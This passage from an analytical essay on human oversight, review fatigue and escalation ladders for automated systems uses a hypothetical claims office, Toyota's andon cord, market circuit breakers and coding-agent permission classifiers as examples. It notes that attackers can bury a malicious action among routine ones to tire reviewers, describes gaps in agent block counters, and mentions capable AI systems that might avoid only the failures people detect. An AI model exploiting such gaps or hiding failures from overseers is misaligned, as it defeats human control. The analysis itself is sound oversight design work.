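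HSE (2016) identifies a similar problem with treating an operator as an independent layer, because the same person may run the process and have to rescue it. The office should therefore give the manager error figures from people who have read a sample of the claims themselves. The brake's controls also need protection from attackers. Perez describes malware that investigators found in a Saudi petrochemical plant in 2017. Its makers had built it to reprogram the controllers that shut the plant down safely.

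### Testing a brake that seldom operates

People notice when a device in constant use fails, but a rarely used brake can stay broken for months until someone needs it. A proof test is a deliberate trial to find such hidden failures. According to IEC's *Corrigendum 1* (2016), an undetected failure can lead to a hazardous event only if the device is needed before the next proof test, so the interval between tests matters a great deal.

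The usual approximation for a simple device is

probability of failure on demand ≈ rate of hidden failures × test interval ÷ 2

The formula divides by two because a hidden failure happens, on average, halfway between two tests, so the device stays broken for half an interval. Suppose the office's brake silently stops working once in five years, perhaps because a password expires or the bank changes the number for cancelling payments. With one test a year, it would be broken on about 10% of demands. The manager also fails to act one time in ten, so the whole brake would work only about eight times in ten. Monthly tests would cut technical failures to under 1% of demands, and the whole brake would then work roughly nine times in ten.

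IEC 61511 requires a test of the whole system, from the sensor to the valve that closes. In the office, this means that the manager orders a stop and somebody checks that no letters or payments go out. Checking only that a dashboard light turns red would leave the most important part untested.

Testing a safeguard can also disable it, as happened at the Buncefield oil depot in England. In the early hours of 11 December 2005, petrol was flowing into a tank when its level gauge stuck. The gauge's three alarms all depended on its reading, so none sounded, and staff were in the habit of waiting for alarms. A separate high-level switch should have closed the valves automatically. According to the COMAH Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, the switch needed a padlock to hold its test lever in the working position. The contractor's staff thought the padlock was only meant to prevent tampering and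 had not fitted it, so the periodic tests left the switch effectively inoperable. More than 250,000 litres of petrol escaped, and the explosion and fire injured over 40 people.

The gauge had been sticking intermittently since August, and the managers and contractors had not dealt with it effectively. IChemE, the professional body for chemical engineers, adds that staff had given up logging the regular faults. Staff also had no confidence in the switch, although maintenance tests had found that it worked. An organisation should therefore end each test by confirming that the brake is ready for use again, and ask the people who work beside it whether they trust it.

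### A brake that nobody uses

According to the training company Gemba Academy, Taiichi Ohno, who developed much of Toyota's production system, said that a line that never stopped was either extremely good or extremely bad. Likewise, if a brake is never used, the earlier checks may be excellent, or the manager may be afraid to stop the office or have forgotten how. Perez adds that people become less vigilant when they monitor something that rarely needs them. If so, successful earlier checks would make the manager less likely to notice when the brake is needed.

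This objection can reverse the result. If the office has only one demand a year, but the manager is so out of practice that the brake works half the time, it would have an unstopped fault every two years on average. The office with 2.9 demands a year and a brake that works nine times in ten would have one every 3.4 years. The original argument holds only if the organisation can keep people ready for something that seldom happens, and can tell whether the brake is rarely used because it is rarely needed.

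Drills keep people ready to use the brake. IEC 61511 requires plants to train operators in how and when to use any manual shutdown switch. The office could hold a short unannounced exercise each month, in which somebody slips a set of plainly wrong decisions into the manager's error report to see how the manager responds. Drills also measure how reliably the brake works, though slowly. The office would need 29 successes in a row to be 95% confident that the brake works at least nine times in ten. If the brake were needed once a year, this would take 29 years without drills, but monthly drills could do it in under two and a half. The manager may still perform better in drills than in a real emergency, because a drill carries less risk than halting thousands of real claims. Some drills should therefore include an actual stop, perhaps on one small type of claim for ten minutes.

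Near-miss counts record the faults that an earlier layer caught, so people can use them to predict roughly how many got further. If the office's checks are independent, its automatic limits should catch three faults for each one that reaches the brake. A year without a stop is no cause for alarm, since an average of one demand on the brake a year would still leave about 37% of years with none. But if the limits catch ten faults in a year and nobody uses the brake, the usual catch rate implies that about three more should have got through, and the chance that none did is only about 4%. The limits may have improved a great deal, but more likely somebody missed a fault that called for the brake. The method depends on people writing the faults down, which the staff at Buncefield had stopped doing.

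Later audits look for the missed demands directly. An auditor in the claims office could have fresh readers reread the random samples from past days, because tired reviewers may have let errors through the first time. Each day's sample contains 120 claims, of which about one would be wrongly decided on a normal day and about 18 during a serious fault. For every bad day, the auditor would then ask who knew, when they knew, and whether anybody considered a stop.

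An audit of this kind has to start with the cases where a stop was warranted, whether or not anyone made one. Perez cites a finding that pilots abandon only about 3% of unstable landing approaches, although the rules require them to abandon all of them. Counting only the abandoned landings would make unstable approaches look rare. Even an audit may miss too much when the AI system is among the most capable. Perez warns that such a system may avoid only the failures that people would detect. If so, a fall in recorded incidents would not show that the danger had fallen.

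### Toyota's andon cord

Toyota is the best-known counterexample to the argument. Workers on its assembly lines have long been able to pull a rope called the andon cord when they notice a problem, and other manufacturers admire them for pulling it often. Gemba Academy reports that workers at Toyota's Kentucky plant pull it 5,000 times a day while building 2,000 vehicles. If frequent use of a brake meant that earlier checks were failing, two and a half pulls per vehicle would be a sign of serious problems at the plant.

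But a pull doesn't immediately stop the line. Lean Blog's *What Toyota's 1992 Booklet Says About Stopping the Line* (2026) describes how, when a worker pulls the rope, a lamp shows which station has the problem and a supervisor hurries over to help. The line keeps moving until the car reaches a fixed position, and halts there only if they haven't solved the problem. The delay gives the supervisor time and keeps the stations in step with one another if the line does halt. A reader's comment on Toyota UK's magazine site quotes the Kentucky plant describing the andon as more of an alert system than a line stop.

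So a pull is a request for help, and the supervisor is one of the earlier layers. A demand arises only when the supervisor can't solve the problem in time. The 5,000 pulls a day could therefore lead to few halts, but the figure doesn't show how many there are, and Gemba Academy's author does not know how often the lines stop. If supervisors failed to solve one problem in a hundred in time, there would be 50 halts a day. A car plant might reasonably accept that many if each halt were short and kept a defect out of a car. How rare stops should be depends partly on their cost, so the argument for keeping them rare is strongest for an organisation like the claims office, where a full stop is expensive.

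Low use of the cord can be a bad sign. Lean Blog's *What Is an Andon Cord?* (2012) cites a 2007 BBC report of about 2,000 pulls a week at one Toyota plant and about two at a Ford plant. The Toyota number is far below Kentucky's, so neither can be assumed to be typical of Toyota. Lean Blog (2007) identifies the Ford plant as a new truck factory in Dearborn, Michigan, and quotes an explanation that the low number came from generations of mistrust between workers and managers. Ford had worked with former Toyota staff for a couple of years before opening the factory and had trained team leaders to answer the calls, but workers seldom asked for help. The explanation is based on the company's history rather than a comparison of defects, but two problems a week would be remarkably few for any car factory.

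The calls also reduce the need for later ones. Toyota keeps its team leaders free of regular production work so they can respond at once. When no one is calling, they are supposed to investigate earlier calls and remove the causes, according to Lean Blog's *Where Was Toyota's First Andon Cord?* (2026). The claims office could copy this by letting any clerk call a team leader about an odd decision, and by welcoming frequent calls while trying to keep full stops rare.

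Toyota's line can keep moving while a supervisor walks to the station because the faulty car is still in the factory, where somebody can repair it. The claims system, however, sends out 20 decisions a minute, and claimants may already be reading them by the time the team leader finds the problem. The team leader should therefore be able to hold similar claims while looking into the call.

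## Upstream review and the limits of the people who do it

The reviewers in the illustrative claims office read 720 of each day's 12,000 decisions before the letters go out. How much harm they prevent depends on which decisions they receive and whether they are still reading carefully when they get to a bad one.

### How cases reach a reviewer

The office uses a risk score to pick the riskiest 5% of its claims. The score estimates how likely a decision is to be wrong or how much damage an error would do. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a similar arrangement, in which people approve individual decisions above a set value or about vulnerable people, and otherwise only monitor the system.

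A person should read some decisions even when the score is low, because nobody can undo them. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Singapore's framework for AI agents lists four reasons to ask a person first: high stakes, an irreversible action, unusual behaviour, and a limit that the user has set. Checking only the irreversible actions can take little work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used the company's Claude model to classify nearly a million randomly chosen actions by AI agents, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. However, the paper's example of an irreversible action was an email to a customer. Every letter from the claims office would count by that standard, so the office needs a narrower rule, such as reviewing only refusals that would leave a family without a habitable home.

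Novel cases are harder to detect. The EDPS warns against assuming that a system will hand unusual cases to a person, since many systems can't recognize cases they aren't equipped to handle. Even a system that registers high uncertainty may carry on unless its designers gave it a way to pass the case to someone. The EDPS would want a welfare system, for example, to alert a person when someone's income records conflict with the income they declared. The claims office could run a separate program that counts how many past claims resemble a new one and sends the new claim to a reviewer if there are few or none.

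### Why the office also reads claims at random

Reviewers who read only the suspicious cases can't tell how often the system is wrong overall. Suppose they find errors in 60 of the day's 600 riskiest claims. If the other 11,400 claims contain another 60 errors, the office's error rate is the usual 1%. But if the risk score has stopped working for one type of claim, the unread claims could contain 1,000 errors, and the reviewers would still find 60.

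Every claim has the same chance of selection in a random sample, so the share of errors in the sample estimates the share among all the office's claims. The daily sample of 120 claims is too small to measure a 1% error rate, since it would contain no errors on about 30% of normal days. A month's samples, 3,600 claims in total, would usually give an estimate between 0.7% and 1.3%.

The random sample is the office's only check on the risk score itself, but a manager looking for savings will be tempted to cut it first because it finds so few errors. Its two reviewers together find about one a day, while the other ten find 60.

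The estimate can still be too low, because it includes only the errors that reviewers notice. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) cites experiments in which people worked better with an algorithm if they made a preliminary decision before seeing its suggestion. The office could have reviewers do the same for its random sample, without telling them which claims came from the sample.

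### Turan's model of a tiring reviewer

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) presents a model in which sending more cases to a person eventually stops being safer than sending fewer. The model covers AI agents that write and run software, and a "guard", a program that decides which of the agents' actions need human approval.

The guard gives each action a risk score *s* between 0 and 100, and somebody sets a threshold θ:

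if *s* < θ, the action goes ahead; otherwise it waits for a person.

Turan then assigns a cost to each result, in arbitrary units.

| What the action deserves | Cost if it goes ahead | Cost if it goes to a person |
|---|---|---|
| Safe to run | 0 | 1 |
| Needs approval | 5 | 0 |
| Should never run | 50 | 1 |

With these costs, if an action is either safe or should never run, it is worth sending to a person once the chance that it should never run exceeds 2%.

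Turan labelled 125 actions by hand: 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as ones to block. Most were deliberately difficult, such as disguised commands to delete files or harmless actions that looked alarming. Turan counts the last two groups as dangerous, so two-thirds of the set is dangerous, but that proportion doesn't show how often agents do dangerous things. To catch every dangerous action in this set, the guard also had to send nearly every safe one to a person. With a penalty of 50 to 1, the policy with the lowest total penalty was to send almost everything. Turan notes that a less extreme penalty would change that.

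So far the model treats the person as infallible. Turan next supposes that the reviewer gets tired, and that the chance of catching a dangerous action is

r(ℓ) = max(r_min, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

Here ℓ is the number of cases the person has reviewed, C is the number they can review before tiring, and r_min is the lowest share of dangerous actions they catch, set at 0.2. With a capacity of 50, the reviewer catches every dangerous action up to the 50th case, 80% at the 60th, and 20% from the 90th onwards.

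Dangerous actions can now get through if the guard lets them pass or a tired reviewer approves them. Turan varied the threshold to find the share of actions that a person should see.

| Reviewer's capacity | Best share to send to a person | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if a person sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
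| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Reviewing everything is worse in each row because the extra cases are mostly harmless, and they tire the reviewer before some of the dangerous ones arrive. An attacker can exploit this by hiding a malicious action behind routine ones. In Turan's simulation, when the guard sends 88% of routine actions to a reviewer with a capacity of 25, an attacker who uses 50 routine actions succeeds 40% of the time. When the guard sends only 26%, the attack fails until the attacker uses about 100. A fraudster could try the same on a claims office by submitting many small, odd-looking claims.

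Turan assumed fatigue in the formula and did not measure it. The finding that too much review does harm follows from that assumption, as Turan says at the outset. The percentages also depend on the 125 difficult actions, so a claims office shouldn't take 72% as a target.

Turan also tested whether reviewers agree about what is risky, using three AI personas (one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance) in place of people. Their agreement was κ = 0.52, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The pragmatic persona called 87 of the 125 actions safe, and the cautious one only 45. Human reviewers may well disagree too, but a test of AI personas doesn't show by how much.

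The result also depends on the order in which reviewers read the cases, which an office can change. In the formula, a case can't affect the ones before it, so if reviewers read the riskiest cases first, any extra low-risk cases come last and can only add to what they catch. The claims office can sort its cases this way because it holds the selected claims, but a coding agent's actions arrive one at a time, so reviewers can't sort them.

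With an illustrative capacity of 50, the formula implies that a reviewer in the office who reads 60 claims a day would miss about 2% of errors through tiredness. If the office added 60 low-risk claims and mixed them in, the reviewer would miss about 34% of the errors in the original 60, but putting the new claims at the end would keep that figure at about 2%. The random sample should not come at the end, though, because tired reviewers would miss more of its errors and make the system look better than it is.

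### What studies of people have found

Two human studies are relevant to the model, though neither measures r(ℓ). In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to open-source software projects. Across 11,429 reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments on particular lines of code fell by 22% between reviewers' first tenth of reviews and their last.

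The most likely explanation for the rise in approvals is that many reviewers were reading the agents' code less carefully, though some of the rise may reflect justified trust. The reviewers whose approvals rose most also tended to cut their comments most, and approvals of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period. The median wait for a review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5, which may mean that the reviewers had longer queues. Yu and colleagues can't exclude the possibility that the agents got better, because they had no direct measure of code quality.

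If so, the office has a different problem from Turan's tired reviewer. A night's sleep should restore someone who has read too many claims in a day, but it won't do much for a reviewer who has learned over several months that the claims are nearly always fine.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, ran an experiment with 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. One group had to approve or block every action. For another group, an AI model allowed eight routine actions and left the other ten, including all seven that overreached, for the person to decide. The first group blocked 59.6% of the overreaching actions and the second blocked 53.9%, so showing people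 fewer prompts did not help them block more overreach.

A third group set rules in advance for money, messages, deletions and private data. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When the assistant asked, they approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions.

Yan's experiment tests another assumption in Turan's model, that a fresh reviewer catches everything. It does not test fatigue, because eighteen actions are too few to tire anybody. Reviewers in the first group approved 40% of the overreaching actions. Some of these approvals were probably harmless, since nearly all the reviewers let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, but the figure is still 32% without that call. Nothing real was at stake, and people may take more care with their own bank accounts, but Turan concedes that real reviewers make mistakes even when fresh.

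An office can measure its own reviewers better than either study could. Turan limits the model to judgments with no checkable answer, but many insurance claims can be checked against the policy and the documents. The office could slip old claims with known errors into the queue and record how many each reviewer catches, by hour of the day and months in the job. Careless review is otherwise hard to see from outside. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes "oversight saturation", in which review becomes reflexive long before a particular failure gets through. Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and having a second person check long runs of approvals.

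The number of cases that reach reviewers also needs a limit. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes that when a system floods people with requests, the organisation should narrow what the system may do or require a second approver. The claims office could easily miss a surge in risky claims, because its rule sends reviewers the top 5%, which is 600 claims a day whether 600 or 3,000 look risky. The office should also count the claims above a fixed score, and hold back a type of claim if the count jumps.

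### Do experienced users supervise better or just less?

Anthropic's usage study shows how people's supervision of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, changes with practice. By default, the agent asks the user to approve each action, but users can choose to have every action approved automatically. Newer users did so in about 20% of sessions, and people with around 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work before the agent stops), compared with 5% for new users.

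Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. The Decoder, a technology news site, was more skeptical, reporting that experienced users grant more freedom but "don't intervene much more often". Both descriptions fit, because the intervention rate nearly doubled but experienced users still intervene in only one turn in eleven.

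The best evidence for a real division of labour is that interruptions did not fall, as they should have if people had simply stopped paying attention. But users interrupt for many reasons. About a third of interruptions supplied corrections or missing technical context. In other cases, the agent was slow, or the user already had enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves. Anthropic adds that experienced users may set harder tasks, which need more input, and that some of the rise in automatic approval may only be people changing a default they disliked.

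There is also evidence for habit. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and users' files. In 80 of them (28%), the user had turned on automatic approval, accepting the risk to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. These users seem to have acted more from exhaustion than strategy. But the reports don't show that automatic approval made trouble more likely, since many people who never had a problem may have used the same setting.

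So the figures are evidence against the simplest version of the habit explanation, but they don't show whether users stop the actions that matter. To find out, someone would have to randomly sample automatically approved actions, identify the harmful ones, and count how many of those the user caught.

Even a favourable answer might not apply to the claims office, because a claims manager can't test a refusal letter the way a programmer can run code to see whether it works. Anthropic expects people to make the shift more slowly, or differently, where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it.

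### Should a person review every decision?

Many laws and guidelines call for a person to take part in the decision anyway. Green surveyed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict fully automated decisions, fourteen stress human discretion, and seven want human involvement to be "meaningful", without defining the word precisely.

People who favour review of every decision want reviewers to catch errors, but also to respond to circumstances that nobody foresaw, which a program applying fixed rules can't do. Suppose a policy excludes damage from neglect, and a claimant left a leaking roof alone for three months while in hospital. Somebody has to decide whether that is neglect. Green accepts that treating individuals justly requires human judgment when a decision depends on ethics or context.

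An appeal is a poor substitute for oversight before a decision takes effect, since many people lack the means or the knowledge to make one. The Global Privacy Assembly, an international body of data protection authorities, holds that oversight is unlikely to be meaningful if people can seek a remedy only after a decision has affected them.

The opposing argument is that reviewers mostly don't provide this judgment. Green found that in the great majority of studies, people fail at the oversight that policies expect of them. London police officers, for example, judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were. When American judges depart from the advice of risk-scoring programs, they often do so to detain people the program would have released. The EDPS describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with AI suggestions.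 Their accuracy dropped significantly when the suggestions were wrong, however experienced the radiologists were.

Worse, according to Green, a nominal reviewer makes a bad system look acceptable and takes the blame for it. Detroit's police chief had admitted that his department's facial recognition system was wrong 96% of the time. But after a false match led officers to arrest the wrong man, he blamed sloppy detective work.

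Palmer (2026), in *The red flag for AI?*, compares universal review to an 1865 British law that required someone to walk with a red flag 60 yards ahead of every self-propelled vehicle. Palmer, who works in cyber security, prefers testing before release, live monitoring, and circuit breakers that halt a faulty system. Anthropic also advises governments not to require approval of every action, though it sells agents and so has a commercial interest in the question. The Singapore Consensus describes such approval as impossible for agents that carry out long chains of actions. It recommends approval at selected points and giving an agent more freedom as it proves reliable.

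Supporters of review can reply that these failures come from bad working conditions. The EDPS lists four things a reviewer needs: a means to intervene, the relevant information, the authority to disagree, and intentions that fit the role. In Poland, employment advisers could formally override a program that sorted job seekers into categories, but they had too many cases and too little training, and some managers forbade overrides. Reviewers can do better when conditions improve. Green cites an evaluation of a child-welfare system in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which found that staff overrode many of the program's errors.

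Palmer's alternatives also don't address the 120 wrong decisions that the claims office makes on a normal day. No circuit breaker or brake will respond to these errors, because nothing unusual is happening. Halting protects people from a fault that affects many cases, but not from the occasional errors of a sound system.

That is the best argument for universal review, but reviewers would again struggle to stay attentive. To read all 12,000 claims, the office would need 200 reviewers, and each would see about three wrong decisions in five days. A reviewer who approved every decision unread would be right 99% of the time. Green doubts that training can solve this, because people keep deferring to automated systems even after explicit instructions to check them. Green would improve or stop using a system so unreliable that it needs frequent overrides.

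The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Palmer would keep a person for "a small class of decisions that seriously affect an individual", if that person can hear the individual's case and change the result. Green would not rely on testing and circuit breakers alone for the rest. Green proposes that government agencies justify each algorithm in writing, with evidence that any human oversight works, and get public approval before using it. Under this scheme, algorithms that have proved trustworthy could largely take over decisions that need little discretion, while people would keep those that need a lot.

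The remaining disagreement is about how many decisions people should make. Choosing them by how much discretion they need seems better than choosing them by how much money is involved. In the claims office, a refusal for neglect should go to someone who talks to the claimant and forms a view before seeing the system's answer. The system can decide a delayed-flight claim without human review, because the timetable is enough to decide it, as long as the office keeps checking its random sample and makes appeals easy.

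## The escalation ladder that leads to a full stop

A reviewer in the example claims office can correct a bad refusal, and the manager can halt the whole office. Most problems need a response between these two. An escalation ladder is an ordered set of responses, from a flag on one decision to a full stop. Each response has its own trigger and holder, the person or program allowed to use it.

*AGENTSAFE* (2025), a proposed framework for governing AI agents, includes a short escalation ladder. The first step slows an agent's use of a single tool. More serious problems lead to a pause, then to cutting off the agent's access to sensitive resources, and finally to a kill switch from which the agent can't recover. The ladder is meant to contain small anomalies without losing useful work, but the paper includes only a plan for testing this, not results. The claims office needs more steps, and none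 can be permanent, because people are waiting for its decisions.

### Seven steps for the claims office

The triggers and times below are illustrative.

| Step | Trigger | Holder | How fast it acts | When it lapses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Flag and log | One decision looks wrong | Any clerk, or a monitoring program | Immediately | When the team leader records an explanation |
| 2. Raise the sampling rate | Three flags on one claim type in a day | Team leader | From the next claim, with a result in an hour | After two days of normal results |
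| 3. Slow the flow | Three errors in 30 sampled claims | Team leader | Within 5 minutes | At the end of the day, unless the team leader renews it |
| 4. Narrow what the system may decide | The errors have something in common | Team leader | Within 15 minutes | After a week, unless the team leader renews it |
| 5. Hold one class of decisions | Errors continue, or reviewers have too little time for other claims | Claims manager | Within 5 minutes | Never by itself |
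| 6. Stop new decisions | A second claim type shows the fault, or nobody can tell how far it extends | Claims manager | Within 5 minutes | Never by itself |
| 7. Halt everything | Records or payments are unreliable, or the system exceeds its permissions | Claims manager | Payments and letters at once, the rest in a planned order | Never by itself |

Steps 1 to 4 let decisions continue. Steps 3 and 4 can safely lapse because the larger sample is still running and would trigger them again. Steps 5 to 7 use the brake, so they hold until a person releases them. At step 6, the system decides no more claims, but payments on earlier sound decisions still go out. Step 7 also stops those payments, along with letters and scheduled tasks.

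The office comes back down the ladder one step at a time. It should require better results to step down than to stay on the same step, or it may keep moving up and down. For example, it could slow the flow of claims after three errors in 30 and restore it only after a sample of 100 contains no more than two errors.

### A fault in one claim type

Suppose water damage, fire, theft and travel each make up a quarter of the office's claims, or 300 an hour. At nine one morning, a software update makes the system misread plumbers' reports and start refusing valid water-damage claims. The error rate for that type rises from 1% to 15%, which adds 42 wrong decisions an hour, at a cost of €8,400. The rate for the whole office rises only to 4.5%, so the fault is easier to see if the office tracks errors separately for each type of claim.

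By ten o'clock, clerks have flagged three odd refusals. The team leader raises the random sample of water-damage claims from 1% to 10%, so reviewers read as many in an hour as they normally do in a day. By eleven they have read 30 claims and found five errors, all of them mistaken refusals. If the system were sound, only about one such sample in 300 would contain three or more errors.

The team leader now halves the flow of water-damage claims and sends every refusal to a reviewer. Narrowing the system's powers this way would not be enough without slowing it down. If the system normally refuses a fifth of water-damage claims, the fault raises refusals from 60 an hour to 102, and the 12 reviewers can together read only 72 claims an hour. At half speed they receive 51 refusals an hour, which leaves time for 21 claims of the other three types. They would normally review about 54 of those.

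At noon, the claims manager therefore holds all water-damage decisions. Reviewers find nothing unusual in recent fire, theft and travel decisions, so the manager lets those types continue, and three-quarters of the day's claimants don't have to wait for the system. In the afternoon, staff restore the earlier software and have it decide the held claims again while reviewers check the results. The manager then releases the hold, but the team leader keeps the 10% sample for two more days.

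### Claude Code's auto mode

Anthropic's Claude Code uses an escalation ladder for single actions. Users accepted 93% of its approval prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Auto mode, which Anthropic described in March 2026, replaces most of these prompts with automatic checks.

Fixed rules allow actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files. They also allow edits inside the user's project folder, because the user can review them later. Everything else, including system commands and web requests, goes to a two-stage classifier. The first stage gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. The second reasons more carefully, but only about actions the first stage flagged. Neither stage sees the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to get an action approved.

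| What Anthropic measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions wrongly blocked, in 10,000 real actions | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overeager actions missed, out of 52 real ones | 6.6% | 17% |
| Data leaks missed, out of 1,000 artificial ones | 1.8% | 5.7% |

An agent's action is overeager when it is meant to help but goes beyond what the user authorised, such as deleting shared files when asked to tidy up. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. Because the 17% figure comes from only 52 cases, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

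When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in total, the agent stops and a person has to decide what happens next. If no person is present, the process ends. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a session with no dangerous actions would need about 5,000 checked actions to reach 20 blocks, so most sessions that reach the limit probably have a real problem. But the counters record only blocks, so dangerous actions that the classifier misses don't count toward the limit.

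Newer figures make ordinary prompts look worse. Users now approve 97% of them, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic also had 1,053 paid testers work on code and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They were not working on their own projects, so they may have taken less care than usual, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test on deliberately ambiguous tasks, found that auto mode missed far more than Anthropic had reported, partly because file edits bypass the classifier.

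The experiment also suggests a weakness at the top of the ladder. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user about each action, the check that performed so badly. Users who see auto mode stop have more warning than the testers had and may look more carefully. But according to *Claude Code Auto Mode*, approving one prompted action resets the counters, so a single careless click can move the process back down the ladder. It might be better to show the user all the blocked actions together and ask whether the session should continue. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of Claude's plans but only 3% of individual permission requests, so they seem to think harder about larger questions.

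OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, has a similar ladder. OpenAI's *Auto-review* gives the limits as three denials in a row or ten within the last 50 reviews. In OpenAI's own use, Codex found an acceptable alternative after more than half of denials, so most didn't need a person. A long session will eventually reach Claude Code's limit of 20 blocks even if it is harmless. But Codex counts only recent denials, so an agent could receive nine in every 50 reviews indefinitely, as long as no three came in a row.

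### Stepped halts in US stock markets

American stock exchanges have used a ladder since 1988, the year after share prices fell by more than a fifth in one day. The present steps depend on the S&P 500, an index of large companies. If it falls 7% below the previous day's close, trading in all shares halts for 15 minutes. A fall of 13% brings another 15-minute halt, and a fall of 20% closes the market for the day. *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, a guide for investors, explains that the first two steps don't apply from 3:25 p.m. It also describes a narrower step, similar to holding one claim type. If a single share's price reaches the edge of a set band and stays there for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes.

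The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) describes how the exchanges have moved the steps several times.

| Steps set in | Falls that halted trading | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | About 12% and 19% | No halts |
| 1997 | About 5.4% and 8.5% | Two halts in one afternoon, the second of which closed the market |
| 1998 | 10%, 20% and 30% | A crash of about 9% in 2010 caused no halt |
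| 2012 | 7%, 13% and 20% | Four halts in March 2020, all at 7% |

The steps set in 1997 were too low and too close together. The exchanges had fixed them in points, and by October share prices had risen so much that the first halt came after a fall of only 4.54%. The second halt came 24 minutes after trading resumed at 3:06 p.m. The short distance between the steps may have increased the selling, since traders knew that the next halt would end the day. The claims office would have a similar problem if one more error could take it from a larger sample to a full stop.

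The 2010 crash showed the opposite weakness. The Dow Jones index lost about 9% and recovered within minutes, so it never reached the 10% step. CME, a futures exchange in Chicago, had a trigger that responded to the speed of a fall instead. It paused trading in one contract for five seconds after a rapid 5% drop. The office could also watch how quickly errors are increasing, in addition to how many there are.

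Critics of trading halts worry about a "magnet effect", in which traders who expect a halt sell early to avoid being unable to trade, and so trigger it. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models this effect and compares the model with trading in S&P 500 futures between 2013 and 2020. As the market came closer to a halt, prices swung more sharply, further falls became more likely and trading increased, as the model predicts.

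Others found no such effect in March 2020. The MWCB Working Group points out that prices fell past the 7% threshold after each halt but never reached 13%, so neither threshold seems to have drawn prices toward it. Research by the World Federation of Exchanges (WFE), a trade body, found that traders tended to trade less aggressively just before the halts. Exchanges have a stake in defending their own rules, and four halts are a small sample. But Chen and colleagues' evidence is also hard to interpret, because the market nears a halt only after prices have fallen a long way, and such days are turbulent anyway.

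The case against tight steps is stronger. In January 2016, China introduced a halt at 5%, which fired on two of its first four days, and soon abolished it. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* found that these halts failed to calm the market. Vereckey reports in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* that Chen would set the threshold according to how much prices normally move, and would look for direct signs that trading has broken down as well as at price. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* presents another model, in which a halt triggered by volatility instead of price reduces the magnet effect.

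Staff who handle insurance claims can react to an approaching step. A clerk who knows that a third flag will mean extra work for the team may keep quiet about it, and a supervisor might hurry claims through before a hold. The early steps should therefore burden staff as little as possible. Reviewing near misses would also help. Rules published by the US securities regulator, the SEC, require American exchanges to review their system for halting trading after any 5% market fall, even if no halt follows.

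### When to skip steps

A ladder with seven steps has six waits, so if each wait lasted half an hour, a serious fault across the whole office could run for three hours before the full stop. The middle steps would prevent some of the 504 extra errors that the fault would otherwise cause in that time, but nobody needs six rounds of evidence for a fault on that scale.

A better rule is to start at the lowest step that would take effect before serious harm occurs. If the bank reports that the system is paying every claim twice, the manager should go straight to step 7. Checking a larger sample would take another hour and only confirm what the bank statement already shows. Anyone who skips a step should act first and record the reason afterwards.

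*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) similarly uses severity to classify incidents in which an AI system works against the people in charge of it, and assigns measures to each class. Lower-class incidents call for closer monitoring and the isolation of particular systems, while more serious ones can justify shutting down networks and cutting off the system's computing power. Responders can therefore choose a measure without first trying all the milder ones.

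Severity can also matter more than doubt. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Tiered Agentic Oversight*, built a hierarchy of AI agents that assess medical cases and pass some upwards. The agents often asked for a human when they were more than 90% confident in their assessment, mostly because they judged the risk to be high or critical. Likewise, a claims system's high confidence in refusing a family emergency housing should not exempt that refusal from review.

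For some actions, waiting for a pattern makes no sense. Auto mode's classifier should never approve sending a user's code or passwords to an outsider, even if the user asks. A user who wants to send them must leave auto mode or run the command personally. The claims office could likewise halt everything after the system's first attempt to change its own permissions.

Skipping to a higher step helps only if that step acts quickly. *AGENTSAFE* proposes that organisations commit to a maximum time to halt and a minimum success rate. In its hospital example, the target is to stop unauthorised access to patient records within 200 milliseconds at least 99.9% of the time. No person can react that fast, so a target like this requires an automatic cut-off. In March 2020, trained CME staff took about a minute to halt futures trading by hand after hearing of each stock-market halt on an open conference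 call, and traders exchanged some 4,400 contracts in the meantime.

### Does the ladder delay a stop that is plainly needed?

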